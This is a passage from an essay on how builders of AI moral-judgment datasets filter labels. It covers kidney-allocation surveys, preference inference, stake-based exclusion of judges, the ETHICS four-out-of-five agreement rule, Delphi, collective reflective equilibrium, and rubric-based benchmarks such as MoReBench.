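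4. **Pose conflicts.** Respondents choose between imaginary patients when one feature favors the first patient and another favors the second. They may also choose to flip a coin.
5. **Build a model.** Machine learning finds out which features affect each respondent's choices and how they combine.
6. **Correct it.** The researchers adjust the model to predict what the respondent would have said without ignorance, confusion or bias.

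The last step involves three kinds of experiment. For ignorance, researchers give respondents different amounts of information and measure how much their choices change. For confusion, they vary the number of features shown, say from three to nine, and look for features that respondents weigh heavily only when many are shown. For bias, they hide features such as race and religion. Since a patient's postal code can reveal race or wealth, they also check whether black patients still do worse than otherwise similar white patients.

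Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used an early version of the survey stages to produce such a list. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, they asked 100 online workers to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. They kept a category if more people named it as one that ought to count than as one that ought not. The five most popular categories follow.

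| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count | Used in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| Health habits, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 | Yes |
| General health | 44 | 9 | Yes |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 | No |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 | No |

All five passed the test, but Freedman and colleagues used only the top three because the numbers dropped sharply after that. They then showed 289 new workers every possible pairing of eight imaginary patients. Workers chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons. They chose a 70-year-old with the same habits and health in 56.1%. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept, and in their simulations the preferences only broke ties between plans that produced equal numbers of transplants.

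Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that researchers who correct people's moral judgments for ignorance, confusion or bias are helping them "apply their own standards". Nearly everyone, they say, agrees that moral judgments shouldn't rest on these faults, and people cite them all the time when they criticize one another. This is their reply to the natural objection that the researchers are putting their own morality in place of their respondents'.

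The reply works well for one of Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's own examples, a transplant surgeon who has to choose a recipient at three in the morning, half asleep and without time to read the charts. Suppose a model of the surgeon's past decisions shows that religion has been affecting them, and the surgeon is appalled. Removing that influence holds the surgeon to a standard the surgeon already accepts. The reply also works for judgments made in ignorance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that the more informed judgment is better if the new information is relevant and the respondent sees it as relevant. The second condition prevents the researcher from deciding alone what counts as relevant.

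It works much less well where people disagree about what a bias is. The respondents in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys largely agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, but they split over mental health, criminal record and the number of children or elderly dependants. A woman might agree that bias is a fault but think that a convicted murderer has a weaker claim to a scarce organ than other patients, and deny that this view is biased. If a builder removes the influence of criminal records from her answers on the grounds that she rejects bias, the builder is holding her to other people's standards of what counts as bias.

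The rule about bias can't be kept separate from the rule about ignorance, because the same fact can be seen as a source of bias or as something judges need to know. Suppose 100 judges must choose which of two patients gets a kidney. One patient has three young children and has waited two years, and the other has no children and has waited three. Sixty judges think that children count and choose the parent. The other 40 go by waiting time, as all 100 would if they didn't know about the children. A builder who regards dependants as a source of bias doesn't tell the judges about the children, and they all choose the patient who has waited longer. A builder who regards dependants as relevant tells all the judges, and the parent wins by 60 to 40. Both builders are trying to remove errors, but they can't know whether to supply or conceal the fact until somebody has decided whether dependants matter,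 which is the moral question the judges were supposed to answer.

The reply would still hold if each respondent's answers were corrected according to that respondent's own list. This is possible as long as every person has a separate model. But eventually a hospital wants one policy and a builder wants one label per case, so somebody has to combine the models. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that there are several competing ways to do this and that it isn't clear which is best.

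The majority usually decides what counts as a bias for everyone. In a survey by Freedman and colleagues, ten people said that age ought not to count. Age still counted heavily in the next stage, and the results include no record of the objections. Small choices in the survey also affect who is in the majority. The instructions gave age as an example of a feature a policy might consider, and the researchers concede that this probably increased its score. They also concede that many more people might have endorsed considering criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly. More people mentioned dependants (18) than objected to considering them (five), but the researchers dropped the feature because it fell below a cut-off for popularity.

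A majority can be wrong about which features matter morally. In a town where most people thought heretics deserved worse treatment, the survey would have listed religion as relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that no survey can reveal which features really should matter, and they say researchers could also exclude features such as race on other grounds. Researchers probably should, but those grounds would be moral convictions that some respondents might not share, so the reply about people's own standards would not cover them.

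The check for hidden racial bias compares black and white patients who are otherwise alike, so someone must choose which factors to match them on. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention that some patients have been on the waiting list longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. If the check compares only patients with equal waiting times, it will miss any disadvantage from having had a worse doctor. Whether that disadvantage is a bias in the allocation or bad luck that the allocation needn't repair is a question about justice.

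Fabi and Hagendorff give up the claim to apply people's own standards. They would let builders train on judgments from the groups they consider most competent or "morally versed" for a task, and judge moral development by standards that philosophers such as Kant and Rawls have proposed. Their precedent is medical AI, where builders accept labels only from experts. But a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, and no comparable test can show that a moral expert was, which weakens the precedent.

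### Telling values from errors

Correcting a judgment for confusion requires distinguishing confusion from sensitivity to context, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge may be hard. Suppose a respondent gives great weight to a patient's children when the survey shows three features, but very little when it shows nine. Perhaps nine features were too many to keep in mind. Or perhaps one of the extra features was a conviction for child abuse, and the respondent sensibly decided that the children were no longer a reason to favor this parent.

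Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the difficulty doesn't go away with more data. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. They described an agent with three objects:

- the policy π, which states what the agent would do in every possible situation
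- the reward function *R*, which states how much the agent values each thing it might do or bring about
- the planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, complete with whatever mistakes the agent makes along the way.

A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the agent's behavior π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer can at best see π and must infer both *p* and *R*. Many pairs fit the same behavior, and some are very different. One example of such behavior is a surgeon always giving the kidney to the younger patient.

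- **The surgeon is flawless.** Let *R* assign 1 to whatever the surgeon does in each situation and 0 to every alternative, and let the planner always pick the action with the highest reward. The surgeon wants the younger patient to have the kidney and never slips.
- **The surgeon is perverse.** Reverse the sign of that reward function, and let the planner always pick the action with the lowest reward. The surgeon now wants the older patient to have the kidney and gets it wrong every time.
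- **The surgeon is indifferent.** Let *R* be zero everywhere, and let the planner produce π whatever the reward function is. The surgeon wants nothing and acts from habit.

Each pair yields the same policy. The perverse explanation is one case of a general construction. For any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the behavior, define a new planner *p*′ that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what *p* would do. Then *p*′(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the opposite values fit the behavior equally well. Watching the surgeon for longer would not help, because this holds even if the observer already knows what the surgeon would do in every situation.

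Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help either. Each of the three explanations above takes only a few more lines to write down than the policy itself, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person's particular values and weaknesses will probably be longer, so a preference for simplicity may count against the truth. They concluded that the observer has to bring in some assumption about what counts as a mistake, which they called normative because observations of behavior alone can't supply it.

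A builder who discards some moral labels as errors is dividing people's verdicts in the same way, into those that reflect their values and those that are mistakes, and the verdicts alone don't determine where the line goes. Some lines are still better than others. It is absurd to think that the surgeon is trying to save older patients and failing every time, and we can reject that idea by assuming only that people don't generally want the opposite of everything they pursue. No one in the dispute about kidneys would object to that assumption. The builder also has a good reason to treat a label as an error if the labeler says "I misread the question" or "I shouldn't have let his religion sway me". The statement is itself more behavior to interpret, so the builder must assume that the labeler means it, but that assumption doesn't favor younger patients over older ones.

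The theorem is also about what an agent wants, and a moral label can be mistaken even when it accurately reports someone's settled, carefully considered values. No method of separating values from slips would detect that mistake, however good its assumptions were. Not every builder needs to separate the two, since a model that only predicts people's verdicts can reproduce both.

### Who has a stake in the verdict

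The rule against interested judges has a reasonable psychological basis, since people who stand to gain from a conclusion are quick to find reasons for it. Courts disqualify judges who have a stake in the case for this reason. In moral philosophy, though, the rule can exclude the people with the best reason to complain.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt discuss an example from the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. A person of color judges that nobody should receive less consideration for being a person of color. Because this judgment bears heavily on her own interests, it seems that she can't count it as considered and has to leave it out when she works out what justice requires. A white person in the same society might be free to use it. Kelly and McGrath think this result is clearly wrong, which gives them a reason to think that the conditions on considered judgments exclude too much.

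Rechnitzer and Schmidt think the example relies on an uncharitable interpretation of the rule. They read the rule as requiring her to look at the judgment as neutrally as she can and ask whether she would still accept it if it didn't affect her. The judgment fails only if she holds it exclusively because of her own interests. It would presumably pass easily, because she would think it just as wrong to give anyone else less consideration on account of race.

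The charitable reading relies on a weaker moral premise than a blanket ban on people with a stake in the outcome. A ban would exclude a mother who puts her own child before a stranger's. The charitable reading includes her, provided she accepts that other mothers may put their own children before hers. It still excludes anyone who wants a privilege they would refuse to others in the same position.

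A dataset builder can't observe this test directly, because it takes place inside the judge's head. A builder could approximate it by showing each worker the case twice, with the roles reversed the second time, and dropping those who change their verdict to suit themselves. This would catch an employer who thinks contracts bind only employees. It is less reliable for race, because swapping the races in a story doesn't swap the history behind them. Someone may approve of a scholarship reserved for black students and disapprove of one reserved for white students, for reasons that don't involve personal advantage. Treating the two scholarships as the same case with the roles reversed assumes that the history is irrelevant.

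Rechnitzer and Schmidt also consider a moral defense of the rule, that impartiality is part of what makes a judgment a moral one. A verdict from a partial point of view would then be no more relevant to ethics than a preference for tea. They argue that this defense wouldn't beg the question in favor of Rawls's principles, because utilitarians are also committed to impartiality. They are right about those two theories. But some people believe that loyalty to a family or a community is a basic source of moral duties, and the defense would classify some of their central convictions as not moral at all.

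Suppose a builder accepts the rule anyway and applies it to labels on racial discrimination in hiring. Which labels the rule excludes will depend largely on what the builder counts as a stake.

| What counts as a stake | Whose judgments the rule removes |
|---|---|
| A payment or threat that depends on the verdict | Almost nobody's |
| The prospect of gaining if the discrimination ends | Job seekers of color |
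| The prospect of losing if the discrimination ends | White job seekers who benefit from it |
| Any effect of the discrimination on one's own chances | Both groups |
| Concern for the standing of one's racial group | Almost everyone's |

The ordinary phrase "stands to gain" suggests the second row, because it takes the present situation as the starting point. On that view, an applicant of color who condemns discrimination is asking for something, while a white applicant who defends it is only keeping what he has. If fair treatment is the starting point, the white applicant is keeping an unfair advantage and the applicant of color is asking only for what she is due. A builder can't choose between these starting points without a view about what each applicant is entitled to. Rawls's 1951 wording, which refers to immediate and personal gain, is closest to the first row. It largely avoids the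 problem but filters out very little.

People may also have a stake that no one thinks to ask about, for instance because of their age. The online workers who told Freedman and colleagues which features should count were between 22 and 64 years old, with an average age of 40, so all of them were younger than the 70-year-old patients in the next stage. A builder who had excluded people over 65 for having a stake, and kept everyone else as disinterested, would have ended up with the same age range. The workers did not necessarily favor age as a criterion out of self-interest, since most of them can expect to be 70 one day.

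Rechnitzer and Schmidt are uneasy about even the charitable version of the rule. They discuss someone whose immediate reaction is "I am being treated unfairly here", and who may not yet have asked whether they would still think so in the other person's place. If the rule excludes such reactions until they have passed an examination, some will never be examined, and often only further inquiry can show whether they rest on nothing but self-interest.

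Having the victim report what happened and someone else judge whether it was wrong works for a stolen wallet, but often not for discrimination, because noticing the injustice may be part of knowing what happened. A colleague who has never been treated that way may see a brusque interview where the applicant saw contempt, though the applicant could be mistaken. A builder who wants judges who know discrimination thoroughly but have never experienced it will have few people to choose from, and most of those will know about it only from what others have told them.

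## Dropping labels through agreement checks and reasonableness tests

Rawls's tests of competence, and the rules against ignorance, bias and self-interest, apply to the person who gave a verdict. Dataset builders more often use easier checks on the answers. They give the same case to several people and keep it if enough of them agree, or they ask whether a reasonable person might give the answer. In most fields nobody would call this taking sides. If four people say a photograph shows a cat and a fifth says a dog, the fifth has probably misclicked. On a moral question, the fifth person may have misclicked or may disagree with the others.

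### How ETHICS chose its cases

ETHICS, the dataset that supplied some of Delphi's labels, went through several such checks. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (2020) to measure how well language models predict widespread moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality.

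Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios. They first had to pass a qualification test, and they received many reference examples. A test that only checks whether people can follow instructions is harmless, but one that people can fail by giving the wrong answer to a moral question selects writers by their moral views. Reference examples can have a similar but milder effect, since writers learn from them what the builders regard as clearly wrong.

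Hendrycks and colleagues avoided asking about divisive topics because they did not want models to classify "ambiguous moral dilemmas". But a case can be divisive without being ambiguous. "I took the money from the table" is ambiguous because the reader can't tell whose money it was, and one more detail would settle it. A story about a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal drug at the patient's request can be clear, and people will still disagree about it. Leaving out ambiguous cases makes the data cleaner, but leaving out clear cases that people disagree about removes moral disagreement from the data.

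The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were in and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones to reduce bias. Someone has to decide which posts are political, and people disagree about cases such as refusing to serve meat at a wedding, which some consider a private choice and others a political act. A moral view that dominates a society completely will tend to pass this filter, because hardly anyone there sees it as political.

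For justice and duty, the workers labeled things people might say instead of acts. They wrote claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", two of them reasonable and two unreasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a claim as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it in typical circumstances. The workers also wrote excuses. When one person asks another to walk the dog, for example, the possible replies include that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago and that the neighbors don't walk theirs.

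This definition favors conventional views. A worker may sincerely believe that a hospital cleaner deserves the same pay as a surgeon because they work equally hard, but also know that few everyday people would say so. Under the definition, that worker would tend to label the statement "unreasonable". An unpopular view can therefore enter the data labeled as a mistake, which does the view more harm than leaving it out. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave this task to GPT-3, an early large language model, they asked whether "most people" would believe the statement reasonable or unreasonable to say. That is a fair question about public opinion, but someone who finds "unreasonable" in the justice part of a dataset called ETHICS will probably read it as a moral criticism.

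### What a four-out-of-five rule does

After the writers finished, five other workers labeled each example about justice, duty or everyday morality, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. For the virtue examples, they asked three workers and required all three to agree.

Suppose that a share *p* of the available workers would call an act wrong and the rest would not. Suppose also that the five relabelers answer independently and that either verdict can win. Then

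chance of surviving with the label "wrong" = 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The first term covers the five ways in which exactly one worker can dissent, and the second covers unanimity. Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* gives the chance that an example is kept with the opposite label. If 80% of workers hold one view and 20% the other, the two chances are 73.7% and 0.7%. The check therefore keeps 74.4% of such examples, and only about 0.9% of those kept have the minority's label.

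| How workers divide | Examples that survive | Survivors with the majority's verdict | Survivors with the minority's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 91.9% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 80 to 20 | 74.4% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 70 to 30 | 55.9% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 60 to 40 | 42.4% | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 50 to 50 | 37.5% | Half carry each verdict | Half carry each verdict |

If a single worker had labeled each of the 80-to-20 examples, a fifth of the labels would have expressed the minority view. Taking the majority of five would have reduced that to 5.8%, and the stricter rule reduces it to 0.9%. A builder wants this reduction if the minority answers are slips, but can't tell from the split whether they are. Answers divide 80 to 20 if 40% of workers click at random and the rest all agree, and also if a fifth of the workers have thought hard and dissent. To find out which has happened, a builder has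 to ask workers something else, such as what the scenario said.

The bottom row of the table shows that the rule keeps more than a third of the examples on which people divide evenly, though it should remove all of them if its purpose is to keep clear cases. Five judgments on such an example are like five coin tosses, which come out four to one or five to nil 37.5% of the time. Half of the surviving examples get one label and half get the other, and in the finished dataset they look as clear-cut as a case on which everybody agrees. ETHICS probably had few such examples, because its writers were aiming for clear cases and avoiding divisive subjects. A builder who relied on the four-out-of-five rule alone would miss many disagreements.

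Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether the four workers also had to agree with the verdict that the scenario's writer intended. If they did, and if the writers were split in the same proportions as the relabelers, 59.1% of the 80-to-20 examples would be kept, and about 0.2% of those would be labeled with the minority's verdict. For evenly divided examples, the share kept would fall to 18.8%.

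Asking more people filters out many more contested cases. With 100 independent voters and a 95% threshold, about two in 100,000 of the 80-to-20 cases would get through, and practically none of the evenly divided ones. But the Reddit voters were not independent, because they could read one another's comments before voting. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the upvotes on every comment that gave a clear judgment, so a popular early comment could win over people who would otherwise have been undecided.

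Like Rawls's demand for agreement among competent judges, the four-out-of-five rule favors no particular verdict in advance, so it does not involve verdict circularity. But it assumes that dissent from a large majority of these particular workers is a sign of a bad example. This assumption is nearly harmless if the goal is to predict widespread judgments. It matters more for the title's reference to "shared human values", because the filter creates some of the agreement.

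Hendrycks and colleagues checked their labels against people outside the original group. Ten English-speaking workers in India relabeled each short example in the test set for everyday morality. Their majority verdict, with ties broken at random, matched the dataset's label 93.9% of the time. In their discussion, the researchers take the remaining 6.1% to suggest some disagreement between cultures, but in an appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and misunderstandings.

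Either way, the figure is weak evidence that people in the two places share their moral views. The examples had already been filtered for agreement, so the Indian workers saw few of the cases people argue about. A majority vote among ten people can also hide a lot of dissent. If each Indian worker had only a 74% chance of choosing the dataset's label on any example, and they answered independently, the majority would still match about 94% of the time. Individual workers may well have chosen the dataset's labels far more often than that, but the published figure would look much the same.

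Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 longer scenarios on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly, and tested whether models' predictions were less confident on these than on the clear cases. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, three models scored 58%, 69% and 56%. Perhaps models trained only on cases where people agree can't learn to recognize disputed ones. Confirming that would require comparing them with models trained on unfiltered labels.

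### Delphi and the missing judges

Delphi's builders inherited these choices when they took the short everyday scenarios from ETHICS. ETHICS labels such scenarios only as clearly wrong or not clearly wrong. The builders needed verdicts in words, so they drew phrases from a list they had written by hand. "I used the food with permission" became an example of something "good", which is a stronger claim than "not clearly wrong".

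Jiang and colleagues present their method as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure, which they describe as "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people". This description omits Rawls's competent judges, which avoids having to define them but also leaves out his reason for treating the judgments as evidence. For readers who believe in objective moral truth, they suggest a different reason. The average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar tends to be closer than a single guess, so combining many moral judgments may bring us closer to the moral truth.

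*A Word on Machine Ethics* had already criticized this kind of reasoning. Its example is a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the real weight. The paper calls the comparison a category error because nobody can measure the answer to a moral question as they could weigh the ox. A moral realist could reply that there is a right answer even if we can't measure it. But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. The paper gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe.

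The paper's other objection is that societies correct such views through argument. Slavery and the persecution of gay people lost support because some people contested what most others believed. A model trained on the judgments of one moment gives users a verdict but no way to challenge it. The paper also notes that the first version of the Delphi study highlighted sample outputs that three of its authors considered approximately correct. A purely descriptive study would have judged the outputs by whether they matched what people say.

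In their revised preprint, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They also reject the criticism that a method can't start from contradictory judgments, arguing that moral philosophers do so all the time and that reflective equilibrium exists to resolve the contradictions.

Jiang and colleagues are right that reflective equilibrium can start from contradictory judgments. But someone using it has to see a contradiction to resolve it and to ask which side has the better reasons. A four-out-of-five rule removes many contradictions before anyone can do that, and settles the rest by majority. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in exactly the way these philosophical methods require. The comparison with the World Values Survey has a similar weakness.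 A survey reports a 60-to-40 split as 60 to 40, while the four-out-of-five rule would drop more than half of such questions and give each of the rest a single answer.

In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) took social questions from ISideWith, a website that matches American users to political parties, and turned them into statements such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment". He then compared Delphi's responses with the users' opinions. Delphi was highly certain about most of the statements, and its certainty was unrelated to how divided people were. Its responses were also closer to the views of some parties than to those of users as a whole. On a closeness scale from 0 to 1, Democrats scored 0.11 higher than users as a whole, and Republicans scored 0.14 lower.

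Rystrøm's comparison doesn't identify a cause. The filters are one possibility, since a model that has seen mostly agreed cases might be expected to be overconfident about disputed ones. But the workers' own politics, the language model underneath Delphi or the builders' additions to the training data could each have produced the political lean. ISideWith's users are also not a representative sample of Americans.

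Jiang and colleagues added more than the corpus on racist and sexist speech. They also trained a second version, Delphi+, on 78,131 queries that the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, most of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This procedure favors Delphi's answer, because a worker who is unsure or in a hurry can leave it alone. But for these queries, Jiang and colleagues kept conflicting answers from different workers in the training data.

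Jiang and colleagues measured the result by pairing 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups and counting every case in which the model's output did not affirm that a group has a right. The failure rate fell from 1.30% for Delphi to 0.68% for Delphi+. They openly treat equal rights as the standard and admit that this excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. This would become circular only if someone cited Delphi+ as evidence that ordinary moral opinion supports equal rights.

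Having too few filters also causes problems. *A Word on Machine Ethics* criticizes Delphi's builders for mixing moral judgments with medical and religious ones, such as the judgments that people with a soy allergy shouldn't drink soy milk and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee. Few people would object to removing the soy milk example. But many Mormons would regard the coffee rule as a real obligation, and a builder who drops it as "not moral" has taken a position on whether religious duties are moral duties.

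### Laundering public attitudes

Builders could also remove judgments openly on moral grounds. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a way to do this when public attitudes feed into policy. They apply it to the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents worldwide preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men and people of high social status over people of low status.

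1. **Collect attitudes.** Researchers find out what the public thinks, through large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries.
2. **Launder them.** Researchers remove answers that depend on wording, order or passing moods. They make sure that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. They may also correct what people say by what people do. For example, under 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive the diagnosis do.
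3. **Compare them with moral theories.** Informed and open-minded deliberators ask which of the remaining attitudes fit the theories that moral philosophers take seriously.
4. **Recommend a policy.** The more theories an attitude fits, the stronger its claim to shape the policy.

At the third step, Savulescu and colleagues would dismiss any attitude that all or most reasonable ethical frameworks reject, however popular it is. They add in passing that some attitudes will obviously fail this test and that researchers would already have removed them during laundering. Laundering, which otherwise deals with the quality of the data, therefore also removes some attitudes because of their content.

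That is only half of verdict circularity, which also requires someone to cite the result as support. Suppose a survey finds ten widespread attitudes. Every reasonable theory rejects three of them, most theories accept six, and the theories divide over the last one. Removing the three during laundering doesn't change the policy, because they would have failed at the next step anyway. But it makes the public seem to agree more with the theories, because the share of attitudes that most theories accept rises from 60% (six of ten) to 86% (six of seven). Anyone who cited the 86% as evidence that the public and the theories confirm each other would be arguing in a circle.

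Savulescu and colleagues' procedure is meant to produce a defensible policy. It leaves the theories unchanged, and they don't claim that it provides new evidence for utilitarianism. They defend overruling the public by pointing out that large majorities once believed that women were inferior and white people superior, and that a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group deserves no weight however many people share it. They use several rival theories rather than one, partly because each rests on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives and psychology may be unusual.

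This answers the charge of verdict circularity well, but much still depends on what counts as "obviously" and "reasonable". Savulescu and colleagues discuss an earlier survey, which one of them had worked on, in which respondents always chose to save people without disabilities over people with them, even when the disability was mild. They note that people who see disability as a mere difference would regard this preference as prejudice, perhaps to be screened out before deliberation starts. Utilitarians might accept the preference if disability makes lives go worse, which is disputed. Whoever removes the preference during laundering has settled that dispute before the deliberators meet. Researchers could avoid this by keeping every attitude in the data until the third step. Attitudes that obviously fail would still be rejected, and the only drawback would be some extra work.

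The test against theories is also more flexible than it looks. In the driverless car example, all three theories that Savulescu and colleagues consider reject the public's preference for saving women, so that preference is dropped. Two of the three support saving the larger number, but a strict reading of the third, a Kantian view, would have us toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. Only two of 109 people in one survey chose the coin, and in this case the public's judgment is kept and the Kantian answer is dropped.

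Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, discusses respondents' preference for saving a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old even if each would live another 20 years. Neither utilitarianism nor the view that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings" of about 70 years supports this preference. Savulescu suggests that the younger person might deserve more because they have had less of a good, and that other philosophers' accounts of what gives a life value could support the same choice. These may be good reasons. But if a preference that two theories don't support can be kept because a third does, its survival depends on how long someone looks for a supporting theory, and few people will look for one to defend a preference they already find repugnant. Savulescu concedes that it isn't exactly clear how to decide whether to change the theory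 or the intuition when they conflict.

### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

MoReBench, a benchmark introduced by Chiu and colleagues in 2025, doesn't use verdict labels. It consists of 1,000 moral dilemmas with scoring rubrics written by professional philosophers. Each rubric lists 10 to 30 weighted criteria for a good response, such as identifying everyone the decision affects. Another AI model reads the response and marks each criterion as met or not met.

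A rubric leaves a model free to reach either verdict, so its author can't directly require the preferred answer. But the author still chooses which considerations a good response has to mention, so a response can lose points for omitting one that another competent philosopher would think irrelevant.

MoReBench's instructions are meant to limit this. Under them, each criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and found that 44% broke it. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane". Zhu and Lazar had the faulty criteria rewritten in more general terms and rescored the same responses. The average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

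Zhu and Lazar conclude that the earlier scores, which had suggested that models reason poorly about morality, partly reflected how the philosophers had worded their criteria. This seems right, but the higher scores after the rewrite are not good evidence that models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Two small models scored 89.0 and 89.5 after the rewrite, about the same as much larger ones, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6.

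OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decided which rubric criteria broke the rule and proposed new wording, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Both were among the 13 models whose scores rose. Zhu and Lazar report that GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three judges they compared, and that all three ranked the human-written rubrics last. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model, but it doesn't rule out a preference the models share. A critic can also ask who decided that the models were qualified to judge the philosophers, which raises the regress of criteria again.

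The rule about generality works much like a four-out-of-five rule for reasons. Suppose a dilemma is about moving an elderly man into a care home, and one philosopher in ten notices that his daughter once promised him this would never happen. A criterion that rewards mentioning the promise breaks the rule, because most good responses would not mention it. The rule protects models from one philosopher's personal preoccupations, but it also removes the credit for noticing something important that others miss. Applying the rule also requires some idea of which responses are good, which the rubric was supposed to establish.

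Zhu and Lazar also had three leading models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. The models' rubrics covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the human ones contained. The same models' ordinary responses had scored only 68% to 72%, so a response can leave out a consideration that the model can list when asked.

In another comparison, 11 models together raised 5,748 points missing from the philosophers' rubrics, which had 2,542 points missing from the models'. The biggest difference was in practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or suggesting steps to take. The two sides were nearly even on consequences. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people would not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration, and on that view much of the models' lead would disappear.

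### Same label, different grounds

Agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about why it is correct. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people and several AI models judge each of 500 examples from ETHICS. For some kinds of example, the people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. When they called an everyday act wrong, they could pick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and gratitude.

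The three strongest models matched the human majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of the examples, but their reasons matched less well. For principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number that both sides chose by the number that either chose. If one person picks harm and justice and another picks harm and gratitude, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. Where only one reason was allowed, they measured how often both sides picked the same one.

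| Type of reason | Between people | Between the strongest models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duty | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The gap between people and models, which Machidon and colleagues emphasize, is fairly small in this table. For everyday morality, two people overlap by 0.42 on average, and a person and a model by 0.35. People who give the same verdict often do so for different reasons. The strongest models resemble each other much more closely, so a dataset that used several of them as independent judges would overstate its independent support.

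The examples came from a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues had already filtered for shared verdicts, but this evidently did not produce shared reasons. The list of reasons is also a filter. Machidon and colleagues adapted it from a tradition in moral philosophy that goes back to W. D. Ross, and it has no entry for loyalty or religious duty. Someone who condemns an act as disloyal has to choose the nearest available principle, perhaps promise-keeping, and the data will then show them agreeing with people who were thinking about promises. Machidon and colleagues also point out that the reasons people and models give may differ from whatever produced their verdicts.

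Different reasons for the same verdict aren't necessarily a problem. Savulescu and colleagues would count it in a policy's favor if people with different moral theories could all accept it. But a builder can't use the agreed verdicts to support one of those theories over another. Suppose five workers all say it is wrong to keep a wallet found in the street, three because the owner suffers and two because keeping it is dishonest. The example passes the four-out-of-five rule. If the owner has instead died without heirs and nobody will miss the money, the three who cared about the owner may change their minds while the other two don't. The rule would then remove this second example because of the 3–2 split, even though it would have shown what each worker cared about.

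## Justifying the filter without assuming its results

A builder who drops a label is claiming that the remaining labels are better evidence. The builder has to defend that claim without assuming that the remaining verdicts are right, because people hoped the data would help them find out which verdicts are right.

### Borrowing a track record

A builder can look to other subjects to justify the filter, as Rawls did when he defended the traits of his competent judge. The builder could likewise prefer people whose past judgments turned out right, but it is difficult to find out which moral judgments were right.

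Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, explain the difficulty by comparing ethics with cancer diagnosis. They were responding to a proposal by Meier and colleagues to train an AI system on the verdicts of clinical ethics committees, which advise hospitals on hard treatment decisions. AI systems that look for lung cancer learn from scans with confirmed diagnoses, including early scans on which radiologists had seen nothing wrong. These systems can therefore learn signs that the radiologists didn't know about and outperform them. Nobody confirms an ethics committee's verdict in this way. If a committee wrongly advises doctors to stop treatment, the patient's death doesn't reveal the mistake. A system trained only on the committee's verdicts can at best learn to repeat them.

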